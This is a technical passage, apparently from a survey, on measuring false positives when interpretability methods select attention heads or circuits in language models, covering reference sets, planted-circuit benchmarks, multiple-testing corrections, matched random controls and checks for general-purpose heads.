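### A reference set that pruned heads outperform

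Andersen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by making their own reference sets with automatic path patching, using the same corrupted prompts as in their other tests. Their docstring results for GPT-2 small show that a mismatch can remain. The 46 reference heads restored 64.6% of the logit difference, while the 52 heads kept by Contrastive-FLAP restored 69.4%. Only 33 of those 52 heads were in the reference set, so the usual scoring counts 19 false positives and 13 false negatives, even though the selected heads do the task better than the reference heads.

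There are two possible explanations. Some of the 19 extra heads may help with the task, in which case they are not false positives in any useful sense. Or some of the 13 missing heads may work against the right answer, as the negative name movers do in IOI, so leaving them out raises the score. Andersen and colleagues accept that the reference set may be neither unique nor minimal. Patching the 32 heads that appear in only one of the sets, one at a time inside each set, would help distinguish the explanations.

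They also compared the automatic sets with sets that they attribute to manual path patching. The last column of the table gives the automatic set's precision if the manual set were the reference.

| Task in GPT-2 small | Manual set | Automatic set | Heads in both | Precision of the automatic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 15 | 21 | 14 | 67% |
| Greater-than | 8 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Pronouns | 7 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
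| Induction | 14 | 22 | 13 | 59% |
| Docstring | 23 | 36 | 22 | 61% |

These are two versions of the same technique on the same model, yet 20 to 41% of the heads in the automatic sets are still "false positives". On four of the five tasks, the automatic set restored more of the logit difference than the manual one. A pruning method with 70% precision against either set may therefore be about as accurate as the reference allows. The thresholds that mattered so much on the greater-than task also matter on IOI, where the number of selected heads ranged from 13 to 115 across 16 combinations of settings.

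### Compiling a program into a transformer

Another approach is to build a transformer whose working parts are known in advance. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, does this by translating programs into transformer weights, with no training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. Tracr turns an operation that gathers values from selected positions into an attention head, and one that computes a new value at each position into an MLP layer. The resulting transformer carries out the program exactly.

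One of the standard test programs outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5. The compiled model has two layers with one head each. The first MLP layer marks each character as "x" or not, and the second layer's head averages the marks over the positions so far. The second MLP layer and the first layer's head do nothing, so a method that selects that head is clearly wrong.

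It is less clear which connections belong in the circuit. The second layer's head also reads directly from the input, but only for position information, which is the same for every prompt. Zeroing this connection breaks the program, while resampling it changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues included it in their reference circuit, but the methods they tested all used or approximated resampled outputs and so gave no basis for keeping it. Miller and colleagues removed such connections from the reference and adapted the two methods that scored whole components to score connections instead. ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and the gradient score then all recovered the circuit perfectly, both for this program and for one that reverses a sequence. The methods' apparent errors came from the reference set and from the way two of the methods were set up.

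Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues reported in 2024 that Edge Pruning, which learns gates on connections, also recovered the circuits of two Tracr models perfectly. But these models have very few components to choose from. Unlike in a trained model, most of their weights and activations are zero, and each piece of information has its own place in the residual stream. In a trained model, many pieces of information overlap in the same directions.

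### Training a network to contain a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made the test more realistic by training new networks to contain the circuits of compiled ones. Each new network has up to four heads per layer, so it can include heads that are not part of the circuit. Training works as follows:

1. Assign each working head and MLP layer of the compiled model to a component in the same layer of the new network, choosing the heads at random.
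2. Replace the output of one working component with its output on another input, in both networks, and penalise the new network if its answer differs from the compiled model's.
3. Replace the output of a component outside the circuit in the same way, and penalise the new network if its answer changes at all.
4. Also penalise wrong answers when nothing has been replaced.

An older method lacked the third step, so components outside the intended circuit could do part of the computation, and the label "not in the circuit" was sometimes false. With the third step, training continued until the 16 main networks passed every replacement test on held-out data. InterpBench now has 86 networks, 85 from Tracr programs and one with a simplified IOI circuit.

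The labels still assume a particular ablation. The third step only requires that components outside the circuit have no effect when their outputs change from one task input to another. These components can still write a constant that later layers depend on. Zero ablation would remove this constant, so a head that writes one might look important, although the benchmark would count that head as a false positive.

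On the 16 main networks, ACDC was clearly better than Subnetwork Probing on whole components (p ≈ 0.0004), a difference that had been hard to establish with published circuits. EAP-IG, which averages gradients at several points, was competitive with ACDC. Estimates from a single gradient did poorly, as expected from the evidence on saturated attention.

### Exact patching below chance

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on a planted circuit and on ordinary trained models. For the planted IOI circuit, a method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct connection above a randomly chosen incorrect one (AUROC), where chance is 0.5.

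Trained models have no known circuit, so the benchmark uses faithfulness there. With $m$ as the logit difference, $M$ as the full model, $\varnothing$ as the model with everything ablated and $C_k$ as a circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the connections, the measures are

$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

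A high CPR means the circuits perform well, and a low CMD means they perform like the full model. The table gives some of the results.

| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC | GPT-2 small on IOI, CMD | Qwen-2.5-0.5B on IOI, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
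| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned masks on connections | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Exact patching, which the gradient methods approximate, did best on IOI in GPT-2 small but worse than chance on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues point out that they could only run it on fewer examples, and that it tests each connection separately. Neither seems enough to explain a score so far below 0.5, since too few examples should push the score towards chance. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, so the measurements contain information about the circuit. Some correct connections may have negative effects and therefore end up at the bottom of the ranking.

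The last row is a poor guide to methods for finding heads, because the benchmark measures size in connections and counts selecting a head as selecting every connection that leaves it. A method that picks exactly the right heads is therefore still counted as selecting many connections outside the circuit.

Three teams submitted eight methods to a 2025 competition based on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports good results from combining the scores of several methods and from discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. The best combination raised CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small to 2.43, from 2.30 for exact patching. But the paper lists no planted-circuit score for any of the new methods, so these performance gains may not reflect better recovery of the right parts.

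A CPR of 2.43 also means that the circuits were, on average, more than twice as faithful as the full model. A method can achieve this by leaving out the negative name movers, so CPR can reward false negatives. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, criticise the measure for rewarding this overshoot. Their method, JuntaLearner, searches for groups of components that do the most damage when ablated together, and it can hold some later components at their normal outputs so that they cannot compensate. On the benchmark's public test data, its circuits had a better CMD than those published for Matryoshka attribution.

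Their IOI results also illustrate why exact patching is a questionable reference. In GPT-2 small, patching the backup name movers as a group had an effect of 0.74, while patching the name movers themselves had an effect of only 0.14 because the backups compensated for them. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged over tests that held later heads at their normal outputs, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Whether a method is right to rank the name movers first therefore depends on which measurement it is compared with.

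### From planted circuits to trained models

How well a method does on planted circuits has not reliably predicted how well it does on other models. EAP-IG was a strong competitor to ACDC on InterpBench, but its circuits kept far less accuracy than ACDC's in the larger Pythia models. Exact patching, in contrast, did poorly on planted circuits, but those results did not reliably carry over to other models.

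Planted circuits leave out much of what causes false positives in trained models. Each InterpBench network does a single task, so it cannot contain a head that serves many tasks but looks specific to one. Backup heads are also unlikely. If another head compensated when a working head's output was replaced with a wrong one, the network's answer would no longer match the compiled model's, and training would penalise the mismatch. The circuits also have to be simple enough to train. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same procedure to 30 more programs, and only eight of the resulting networks passed its checks.

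These models are still useful for catching faulty code and for testing a method on a task where at least the intended answer is clear. If a method fails on them, the failure needs an explanation. But a false-positive rate measured on a planted circuit probably underestimates the rate on a model like Llama-3.1-8B, and there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for such a model.

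### Many circuits for the same task

There may be no single correct circuit for a task. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky found signs of this in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020). They pruned heads and MLP layers from BERT models trained on particular tasks and kept most of the performance. But the surviving parts varied between training runs, and even the worst subnetworks learned the tasks fairly well when retrained. Because these subnetworks were retrained, their performance is better evidence of what BERT's parts can learn to do than of what the original model used them for.

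Méloux and colleagues (2025) removed that ambiguity by checking every possible circuit in very small networks trained on logical functions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that they found many different circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and that a single circuit often had several valid interpretations. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size. These networks had no attention heads, so the result left open whether language models have the same problem.

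Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues address this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their main task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. They used five word sets, four drawn from different frequency bands in the training data and one mixed. They ran ACDC three times for each model and word set, with different words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

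In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band had an overlap of only 0.385 (the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one), compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. But a circuit from one run worked almost equally well on the words from another run in the same band, with accuracy between 99.0 and 101.7% of its original value. Connections that ACDC had selected for only one band also raised accuracy on the other bands, by 81 to 97% as much as on their own band.

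Some transfer was less complete in the largest model, where circuits for common words reached 72% accuracy on rare ones, while circuits for rare words reached 92% on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. The pattern did not recur in a second task on subject-verb agreement.

The search for a shared mechanism kept only the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In models above 70 million parameters, this core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Requiring connections to appear in all five conditions was too strict, since the resulting core kept 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. This is probably because the largest model has more alternative routes and ACDC keeps a different one each time.

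The heads differed less than the connections. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of induction heads were in the strict core. The connections unique to one condition came disproportionately from heads that attend mainly to the first token or spread their attention widely.

A coarse test can hide these differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues retested the strict core but kept every connection leaving its components, including those ACDC had rejected. Accuracy rose by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest, where it went from about 12% to about 97%. Keeping the extra connections seriously inflates the score for the selected connections, but the result partly supports the list of heads, because the components in the strict core are nearly enough for the task when all their outgoing connections are kept. The higher score doesn't show which of those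 connections the model needs.

The tests might be unable to detect different mechanisms. This was checked with small transformers trained on a task with two rules. The opening word determined whether the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six networks, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and using the table depended on MLP layers. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.211, and adding the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect a large difference between mechanisms, but two mechanisms that both rely on attention heads might be harder to distinguish.

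### False positives when several sets work

If several sets of heads are each sufficient for a task, whether a head is a false positive depends on what is claimed about it. In the table, a sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its heads makes it insufficient.

| Claim | A false positive is a head that |
|---|---|
| The task needs this head | at least one sufficient set leaves out |
| The head can help do the task | no minimal sufficient set includes |
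| This circuit needs the head | the circuit does equally well without |

Suppose the earlier example, in which either head A or head B is enough, also has a head C that does nothing. A is a false positive under the first claim but not under the other two, provided the circuit does not also contain B. C is a false positive under all three claims. Scoring against a reference set that contains only B would count A and C as the same kind of error.

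Nobody can list every sufficient set in a large model, but repeated searches give a sample of them. If $C_1, \ldots, C_R$ are the sets from $R$ searches, the share that includes head $h$ is

$$p_h = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbf{1}[h \in C_r]$$

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the heads that most of them select. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads that do nothing for the task, and each search independently selects each of them with 10% probability. One search returns about 102 false positives. Keeping only heads selected in at least two of three searches leaves about 29, and requiring at least three of five leaves about nine.

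The majority rule also discards heads that can substitute for each other. If every search picks either head A or head B at random, each head has a 50% chance of missing the majority. With ten interchangeable heads, each would appear in about a tenth of the searches, about as often as a useless head. To tell interchangeable heads from useless ones, researchers can remove a head from a circuit that contains it. Removing A from a circuit that lacks B breaks the circuit, while removing a useless head has no effect.

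A high $p_h$ is also weaker evidence if all the searches use the same method. Curvature can make a gradient estimate too high on every sample of prompts, and every search can select a general head because every task needs it. Agreement between methods with different weaknesses is stronger evidence, but in the Pythia experiments, the connections that ACDC and EAP-IG selected had an overlap of only 0.28 to 0.60 at equal circuit sizes.

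## Tests against chance and against general damage

Some heads will rank highest even if the scores are pure noise. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matters to a task, so each measured effect is random error with a standard deviation of 1. The largest effect will average about 2.6, and the five largest about 2.2. A researcher who picks those five heads and reports the same measurements as evidence will seem to have found relevant heads, but their effects will average about zero on new prompts. This selection bias affects every method that keeps the highest scores from a long list.

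Testing each head for significance still produces false positives. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the head has no effect, and the usual cutoff is 0.05. If no head matters, 5% will pass by chance on average, which is 7.2 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small and 51.2 of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Correcting for many tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests, so with 144 heads each p-value has to be below 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but it can miss many real effects.

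The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, limits the false discovery rate instead. Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, describe this rate informally as the expected share of false selections among everything selected. At a rate of 10%, a list of 100 heads should contain no more than about 10 false ones on average. For $N$ heads and a target rate $q$, the steps are:

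1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, so that $p_{(1)}$ is the smallest.
2. Find the largest rank $i$ for which $p_{(i)} \le iq/N$.
3. Select the head at that rank and all heads with smaller p-values.

Here is an invented example with $N = 144$ and $q = 0.05$, in which all the later p-values are above their limits.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00035 | Yes |
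| 2 | 0.0005 | 0.00069 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.00104 | No |
| 4 | 0.0013 | 0.00139 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0040 | 0.00174 | No |
| 6 | 0.0090 | 0.00208 | No |

The fourth head is the last one whose p-value is within its limit, so the procedure selects the first four heads, including the third, whose p-value is above its limit. A Bonferroni correction would select only the first head, while an uncorrected cutoff of 0.05 would select all six and probably several more.

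The original guarantee assumes independent tests, but researchers usually test all heads on the same prompts, so the errors are correlated. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that the guarantee also holds under some kinds of positive dependence, which might include the case where a few odd prompts inflate many heads' effects together. But heads that substitute for each other could have errors in opposite directions, because a sample with more prompts that rely on head A has fewer that rely on head B. A version valid under any dependence divides $q$ by $1 + \frac12 + \ldots + \frac1N$, about 5.55 for 144 heads. In the example, this lowers the first limit to 0.00006, and no head passes.

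Testing whether a head's effect differs from zero is also a rather weak test, even with corrected p-values. Almost every head probably has some tiny effect on almost every task, so with enough prompts nearly all of these effects will be statistically significant. To find out whether a head's effect is unusually large, researchers have to compare it with the effects of other heads.

### Held-out prompts and matched controls

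The simplest protection against selection bias is to choose heads on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another. *ObserverBench* (2026) did this for heads that retrieve a value from the prompt. It ranked 784 heads by attention to the right value, mean-ablated the top 32 on separate prompts, and kept eight. It then ablated these eight on another 256 prompts and compared them with eight controls. Each control came from the same layer as the head it matched, shared its keys and values, and had a similar output size. The selected heads had a much larger effect than the controls, and their effect was also larger under zero ablation.

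Matching by layer matters because early heads feed everything that comes later, so removing them may do more damage whatever the task. Controls also need to come in sets of the same size, since removing more heads usually does more harm. If $k$ of $B$ random control sets have an effect at least as large as the selected set's, the Monte Carlo p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

The selected set counts as one more draw because, if it were no different from a random set, it would be equally likely to have any rank among the $B+1$ sets. With five control draws, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/6, or about 0.167, even if the selected heads beat all five by a wide margin. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, used 250 draws for its closest comparisons, so the smallest possible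 p-value was about 0.004.

Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, looked for heads that link a cultural item, such as the Holi festival, to the people associated with it. They found two or three such heads in each of four instruction-tuned models. Blocking these heads' attention from the group's name to the item weakened the association by 12 to 24%. They repeated the intervention on 100 random sets of heads per model, drawn from the same layers. This changed the association by almost nothing on average, with a standard deviation of 1% or less, and none of the 400 random sets matched the effect of the selected heads.

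Floro and Benedetto define the p-value as the fraction of random sets that do at least as well, which is zero here. The formula above gives about 0.01 for each model, which is still good evidence. They also found that the same heads mattered in the four base models, which were not used to select them. They used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to correct for testing eight models, not for searching through all the heads.

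A random control doesn't correct for selection bias if the researcher reuses the prompts used to select the heads, because chance errors on those prompts favored the selected heads over the random ones. A convincing test therefore needs both held-out prompts and matched controls, since they solve different problems.

### Five heads for copying in GPT-2 small

Huang combined the two tests after fixing code that had zeroed the wrong vector. In the copying task, GPT-2 small reads four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and must then predict the fourth. Huang generated 200 examples and set half aside before measuring any head. He used the other half to find the five heads whose removal most lowered the log-probability of the right word.

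The table compares these heads with 1,000 random sets of five heads. Effects are in nats (natural-log units), and the ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the random sets. The specificity rows subtract the effect on arithmetic from the effect on copying.

| Measure | Selected heads | Random heads | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, any layer | 0.412 | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.001 |
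| Copying, same layers | 0.412 | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.001 |
| Specificity to copying | 0.139 | 0.011 (−0.130 to 0.163) | 0.078 |
| Specificity, 500 examples per task | 0.056 | | 0.274 |

No random set matched the selected heads' effect on copying, so p is 1/1,001. A p-value this low is likely even if no head has a large effect, because the ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974), and the top five heads in such a stable ranking will almost always beat random sets on new prompts. The size of the difference is more informative. On average, removing one of the selected heads did about 14 times as much damage as removing a random head.

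Huang calculated the control effects by averaging results from removing single heads, so the test needed no extra runs of the model. But averaging single-head results doesn't measure the effect of removing five heads together, and it can miss heads that have backups.

The specificity results are much weaker. Ablating the same five heads lowered the log-probability of arithmetic answers by 0.273 (0.412 − 0.139), about two thirds of the effect on copying. About one in 13 random sets was at least as specific. Huang then repeated the experiment once with 500 examples per task, having committed in advance to reporting the result. The selected heads still clearly beat both kinds of control on copying, but their specificity fell by more than half, so the first specificity result was probably at least partly luck.

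The same procedure did find specific heads in DistilGPT2, where the selected heads had a specificity of 0.492, compared with 0.023 for random heads (p = 0.001). The test can therefore detect specificity, so insensitivity alone does not explain its failure in GPT-2 small. In both models, however, "specific" means only that the heads mattered more to copying than to an arithmetic task that neither model could do.

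### Hypothesis tests for whole circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied significance tests to six published circuits. Three of their tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half the prompts. The test allows the circuit's share to be between 40 and 60%.
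- **Independence.** After removal of the circuit, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relationship to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should change its score more than removing a useless one. For comparison, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit, assume that these are useless, and remove connections from them. A circuit connection counts as unnecessary if its effect doesn't exceed at least 90% of these random effects.

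Two more tests compare the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing random sets of connections of the same size. One test draws the random connections from outside the circuit, and the other draws them from the whole model. The circuit passes if removing it does more damage than removing a random set in significantly more than 90% of comparisons. With 100 random sets and a significance cutoff of 0.05, that means at least 96 comparisons.

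| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | More damaging than outside connections | More damaging than connections from whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass | | |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear | Pass | Fail |

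The IOI and greater-than circuits are from GPT-2 small, while the induction and docstring circuits are from much smaller models without MLP layers. The paper's main results list the docstring circuit as passing the minimality test, but its appendix reports that fewer than half of the connections beat the random ones, so the result is unclear.

None of the circuits found in trained models passed the equivalence test. The IOI circuit outperformed the full model on 24% of prompts, and the other three on 3 to 10%. But the test counts only whether the circuit or the model scores higher on each prompt, so a circuit that scored just below the model every time would fail badly. Minimality is more relevant to finding false positives. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and about half of the greater-than circuit's without much loss of faithfulness. However, a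 head can still be necessary even if some of its connections are not.

The three ideal tests start from the assumption that the circuit is ideal, and the circuit passes unless the data contradict this. A small sample therefore makes passing easier, not harder as is usual. The Bonferroni correction also makes passing easier, because it requires stronger evidence to declare any connection unnecessary. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these tests miss a flawed circuit.

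Another test compared how closely circuits and random sets of connections reproduce the model's scores. The IOI and greater-than circuits did better than random sets containing 90% of the model's connections, presumably because even sets that large usually lack a connection the task needs. So the published circuits are far better than chance, but they probably include parts that the task does not need.

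For IOI and greater-than, replacing the circuit's activations with those from a corrupted prompt changed the score more than replacing the whole model's activations did. This did not happen with zero ablation. Replacing all the activations gives the model's normal answer to the corrupted prompt, but replacing only the circuit's mixes signals from two prompts, so some of the damage seen in a removal test may come from this mixing.

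### Resampling the prompts

Testing a finished circuit does not show whether the same search would find it again. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They first compared the effects of individual connections across prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean with exact patching, but often larger than the mean with attribution patching, so the attribution approximation adds noise.

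The averages can still be useful. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of about 10% of the mean. But even errors this small can move connections close to the cutoff in or out of the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues then measured how much the circuits found by EAP-IG changed between datasets, rather than the variance of individual scores. They bootstrapped the original dataset, drawing prompts with replacement to create 100 new datasets, and ran the whole search on each. Circuits from different datasets had an average overlap of 0.561. The overlap was 0.790 with freshly generated prompts and 0.799 with paraphrased ones. It may be lower with bootstrapping partly because each resampled dataset repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the originals.

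Some of these circuits also reproduce the model badly. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the IOI circuits found with seven different settings had only 3 to 12 connections, and their predictions differed from the model's on 69 to 82% of prompts. Their low overlap is therefore weak evidence about how much working circuits overlap. The greater-than results are stronger evidence, because five of the settings gave circuits with the same 20% error, yet their overlap with the most typical circuit ranged from 0.09 to 0.57.

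Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. This threshold would catch circuits that depend heavily on the sample, but it could reject a search that picks at random between equally good alternatives. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits with low overlap worked about equally well on each other's inputs, in tests that could reliably detect differences of roughly 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points.

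Head rankings may be more stable than these connection-level circuits. Huang's rank correlation of 0.974 came from exact ablation averaged over 100 prompts, with no cutoff that could turn a small error into a different selection. The two studies differ in too many ways to say how much of the difference in stability is due to using heads instead of connections.

### Methods applied to random networks

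In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had deliberately not corrected for multiple tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should check methods for explaining neural networks in a similar way, by running the whole method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and seeing whether it still produces an explanation.

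The proposed test uses the same Monte Carlo formula, but each control draw is a new random network. The paper's experiments are on probes (simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations), not on heads. In one experiment, probes used BERT's activations to predict whether film reviews were positive. At every layer, they did much better than guessing but not significantly better than probes trained on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those trained on the random networks.

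The random networks do well because information about the words survives random layers. Guessing is therefore the wrong baseline for a claim that training created the information. The same concern applies to K-MSHC, which also relies on such a classifier.

Ordinary head ablation is less prone to this problem. A random network has little preference for "Mary" over "John", so removing a head can't reduce that preference much. Ranking the heads will still produce a top five, but their effects will be tiny. The check is more important for learned gates, especially those that act on individual weights, because of Wen and colleagues' theorem about pruning random transformers.

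One possible objection is that these failures call for better methods, not more statistics. The paper answers that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's complexity, are already statistical remedies. Another objection is that an explanation only has to be useful. The paper agrees that explanations should be useful but points out that a method can appear useful on a benchmark without a proper baseline. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, not test them.

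The paper itself calls the random-network test a low bar. A random network has neither task-specific nor general heads, so passing the test doesn't show which kind a method has found. The test also can't help choose between several circuits that all work in the trained model.

### Knockoffs

Barber and Candès's knockoff method limits the false discovery rate by giving every candidate a fake competitor. Each knockoff has the same statistical relationships to the other candidates as the original has, but carries no additional information about the outcome. The researcher fits one model with all the originals and knockoffs and computes

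$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight of candidate $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight of its knockoff. A useless candidate is equally likely to win or lose against its knockoff, so the number of large negative values gives an estimate of how many large positive ones are false. The selection threshold is the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

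*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this to sparse autoencoder features, which are patterns that a second network learns to extract from a model's activations. With a target rate of 10%, the method selected 129 of the 512 most active features in one layer of Pythia-70M as related to whether a film review was positive. The guarantee depends on a good statistical model of the features. Enkhbayar treated them as normally distributed, which is questionable for features designed to be zero most of the time. The method tests whether a feature is associated with the label, not whether the language model uses it.

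There appears to be no published application of knockoffs to attention heads. They would be easiest to add to searches that remove random groups of heads, such as Bair and colleagues' compressed-sensing method. If the masks switch off each head independently, a second set of random masks that nobody applies to the model provides valid knockoffs. The regression would then include 1,024 real heads and 1,024 fake ones. (Balanced masks would need a more careful construction.)

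But this would not work for very short lists. Because of the 1 in the numerator, a target rate of 10% requires at least ten selections, even if no knockoff scores well. For a list of five heads, the lowest possible rate is 20%. If only two heads matter much to mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, as Bair and colleagues found, the method might select nothing. In that case, a better test is to remove the few best candidates on new problems and compare the effect with that of removing random heads.

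### Damage to unrelated tasks

Heads can pass every test against chance and still be general heads. Bair and colleagues therefore also computed a general score after removing the heads they had selected. This score is the average accuracy on four benchmarks: HellaSwag, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), ARC Challenge (school science questions) and MMLU. Removing five mathematics heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 40.6 points on average, but the general score by only 1.0 point.

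Their searches also returned universal heads in all three Llama models and two of the three Qwen models. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing one of these heads. The mathematics and code columns each average two benchmarks.

| Model and head | Mathematics | Code | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1.29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | −37.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1.31 | −81.2 | −40.9 | −25.8 |
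| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −13.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.3 | −40.5 | −43.5 | −5.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, 0.27 | −19.7 | −44.5 | −1.9 |

Removing head 1.29 does almost total damage to both mathematics and general ability. The score falls about twice as far in mathematics because of how the benchmarks work. The intact model scores 81.9% on mathematics and can lose nearly all of it. It averages 71.7% on the four general benchmarks, where guessing would give about 31%, so that score can fall by only about 40 points before it reaches chance. Removing the head lowers it by 37.9 points.

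The model's outputs also show that the head is not specific to mathematics. Without it, the model often repeats a single sentence on GSM8K, and it repeats a single punctuation mark on one of the code benchmarks. A model that had lost only its mathematical ability would be more likely to write coherent solutions with wrong answers. Reading a few outputs is quick and can reveal general damage that an accuracy score does not.

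Whether a head looks universal depends on the comparison tasks. Removing head 1.31 lowers the mathematics score by 81 points but the MMLU score by only 0.2, so a study that used MMLU as its only control would call it a mathematics head. Removing head 1.29 has almost no effect on Bair and colleagues' tests of swearing and rhyming, so it would look specific if those were the controls. In Qwen-2.5-14B, removing head 0.27 lowers the general score by 1.9 points, slightly less than removing the five heads that Bair and colleagues list as specific to code. Its effect on mathematics shows that it is universal.

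The control tasks should also include one with the same format as the target task. Bair and colleagues searched for heads behind WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the two smaller Llama models, one or two heads accounted for most of the effect. Removing just one of them reduced accuracy to near chance on both WMDP and MMLU, which has the same format but mostly harmless content. Accuracy on the other three general benchmarks hardly changed. Without the MMLU results, these would have looked like heads for hazardous knowledge. Bair and colleagues conclude that they help the models answer multiple-choice questions about knowledge.

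A selected head might instead matter only to one benchmark, which can be tested with a second dataset that measures the same ability in a different format. Removing the five heads found with GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution, lowered accuracy on a set of plain arithmetic problems by 60.2 points. Removing the five found with arithmetic lowered GSM8K accuracy by 37.2 points. The two sets had two heads in common. Together with the small loss on general benchmarks, these results are good evidence that at least some of the selected heads are specific to calculation and not to one dataset.

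## Attention patterns, readable information and transfer between prompts

Researchers can know that a head matters to calculation, and to little else, without knowing what it does. The quickest clue is where the head attends, and researchers have turned several attention patterns into scores. These scores don't require ablation, so they can also be used to search for heads with little compute, but they produce their own false positives.

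### Induction and retrieval scores

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by two properties on a text of repeated random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one, and it raises that token's score. The usual induction score measures only the attention. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compute it on 50 random tokens $r_1, \ldots, r_{50}$ followed by the same tokens again, $r'_1, \ldots, r'_{50}$:

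$$S_{\text{ind}}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} A^h_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

The score is the sum of the attention weights from the second copy of each token to the token after its first copy, divided by the total attention. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is averaged over 1,000 random texts.

A head can score highly on attention without doing much copying. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in a 13-billion-parameter model with an attention score of 0.85 but a copying score of 0.20. In translated sentences, this head attends to the matching word in the other language. The researchers suspect that later layers have to process its output before it affects the prediction.

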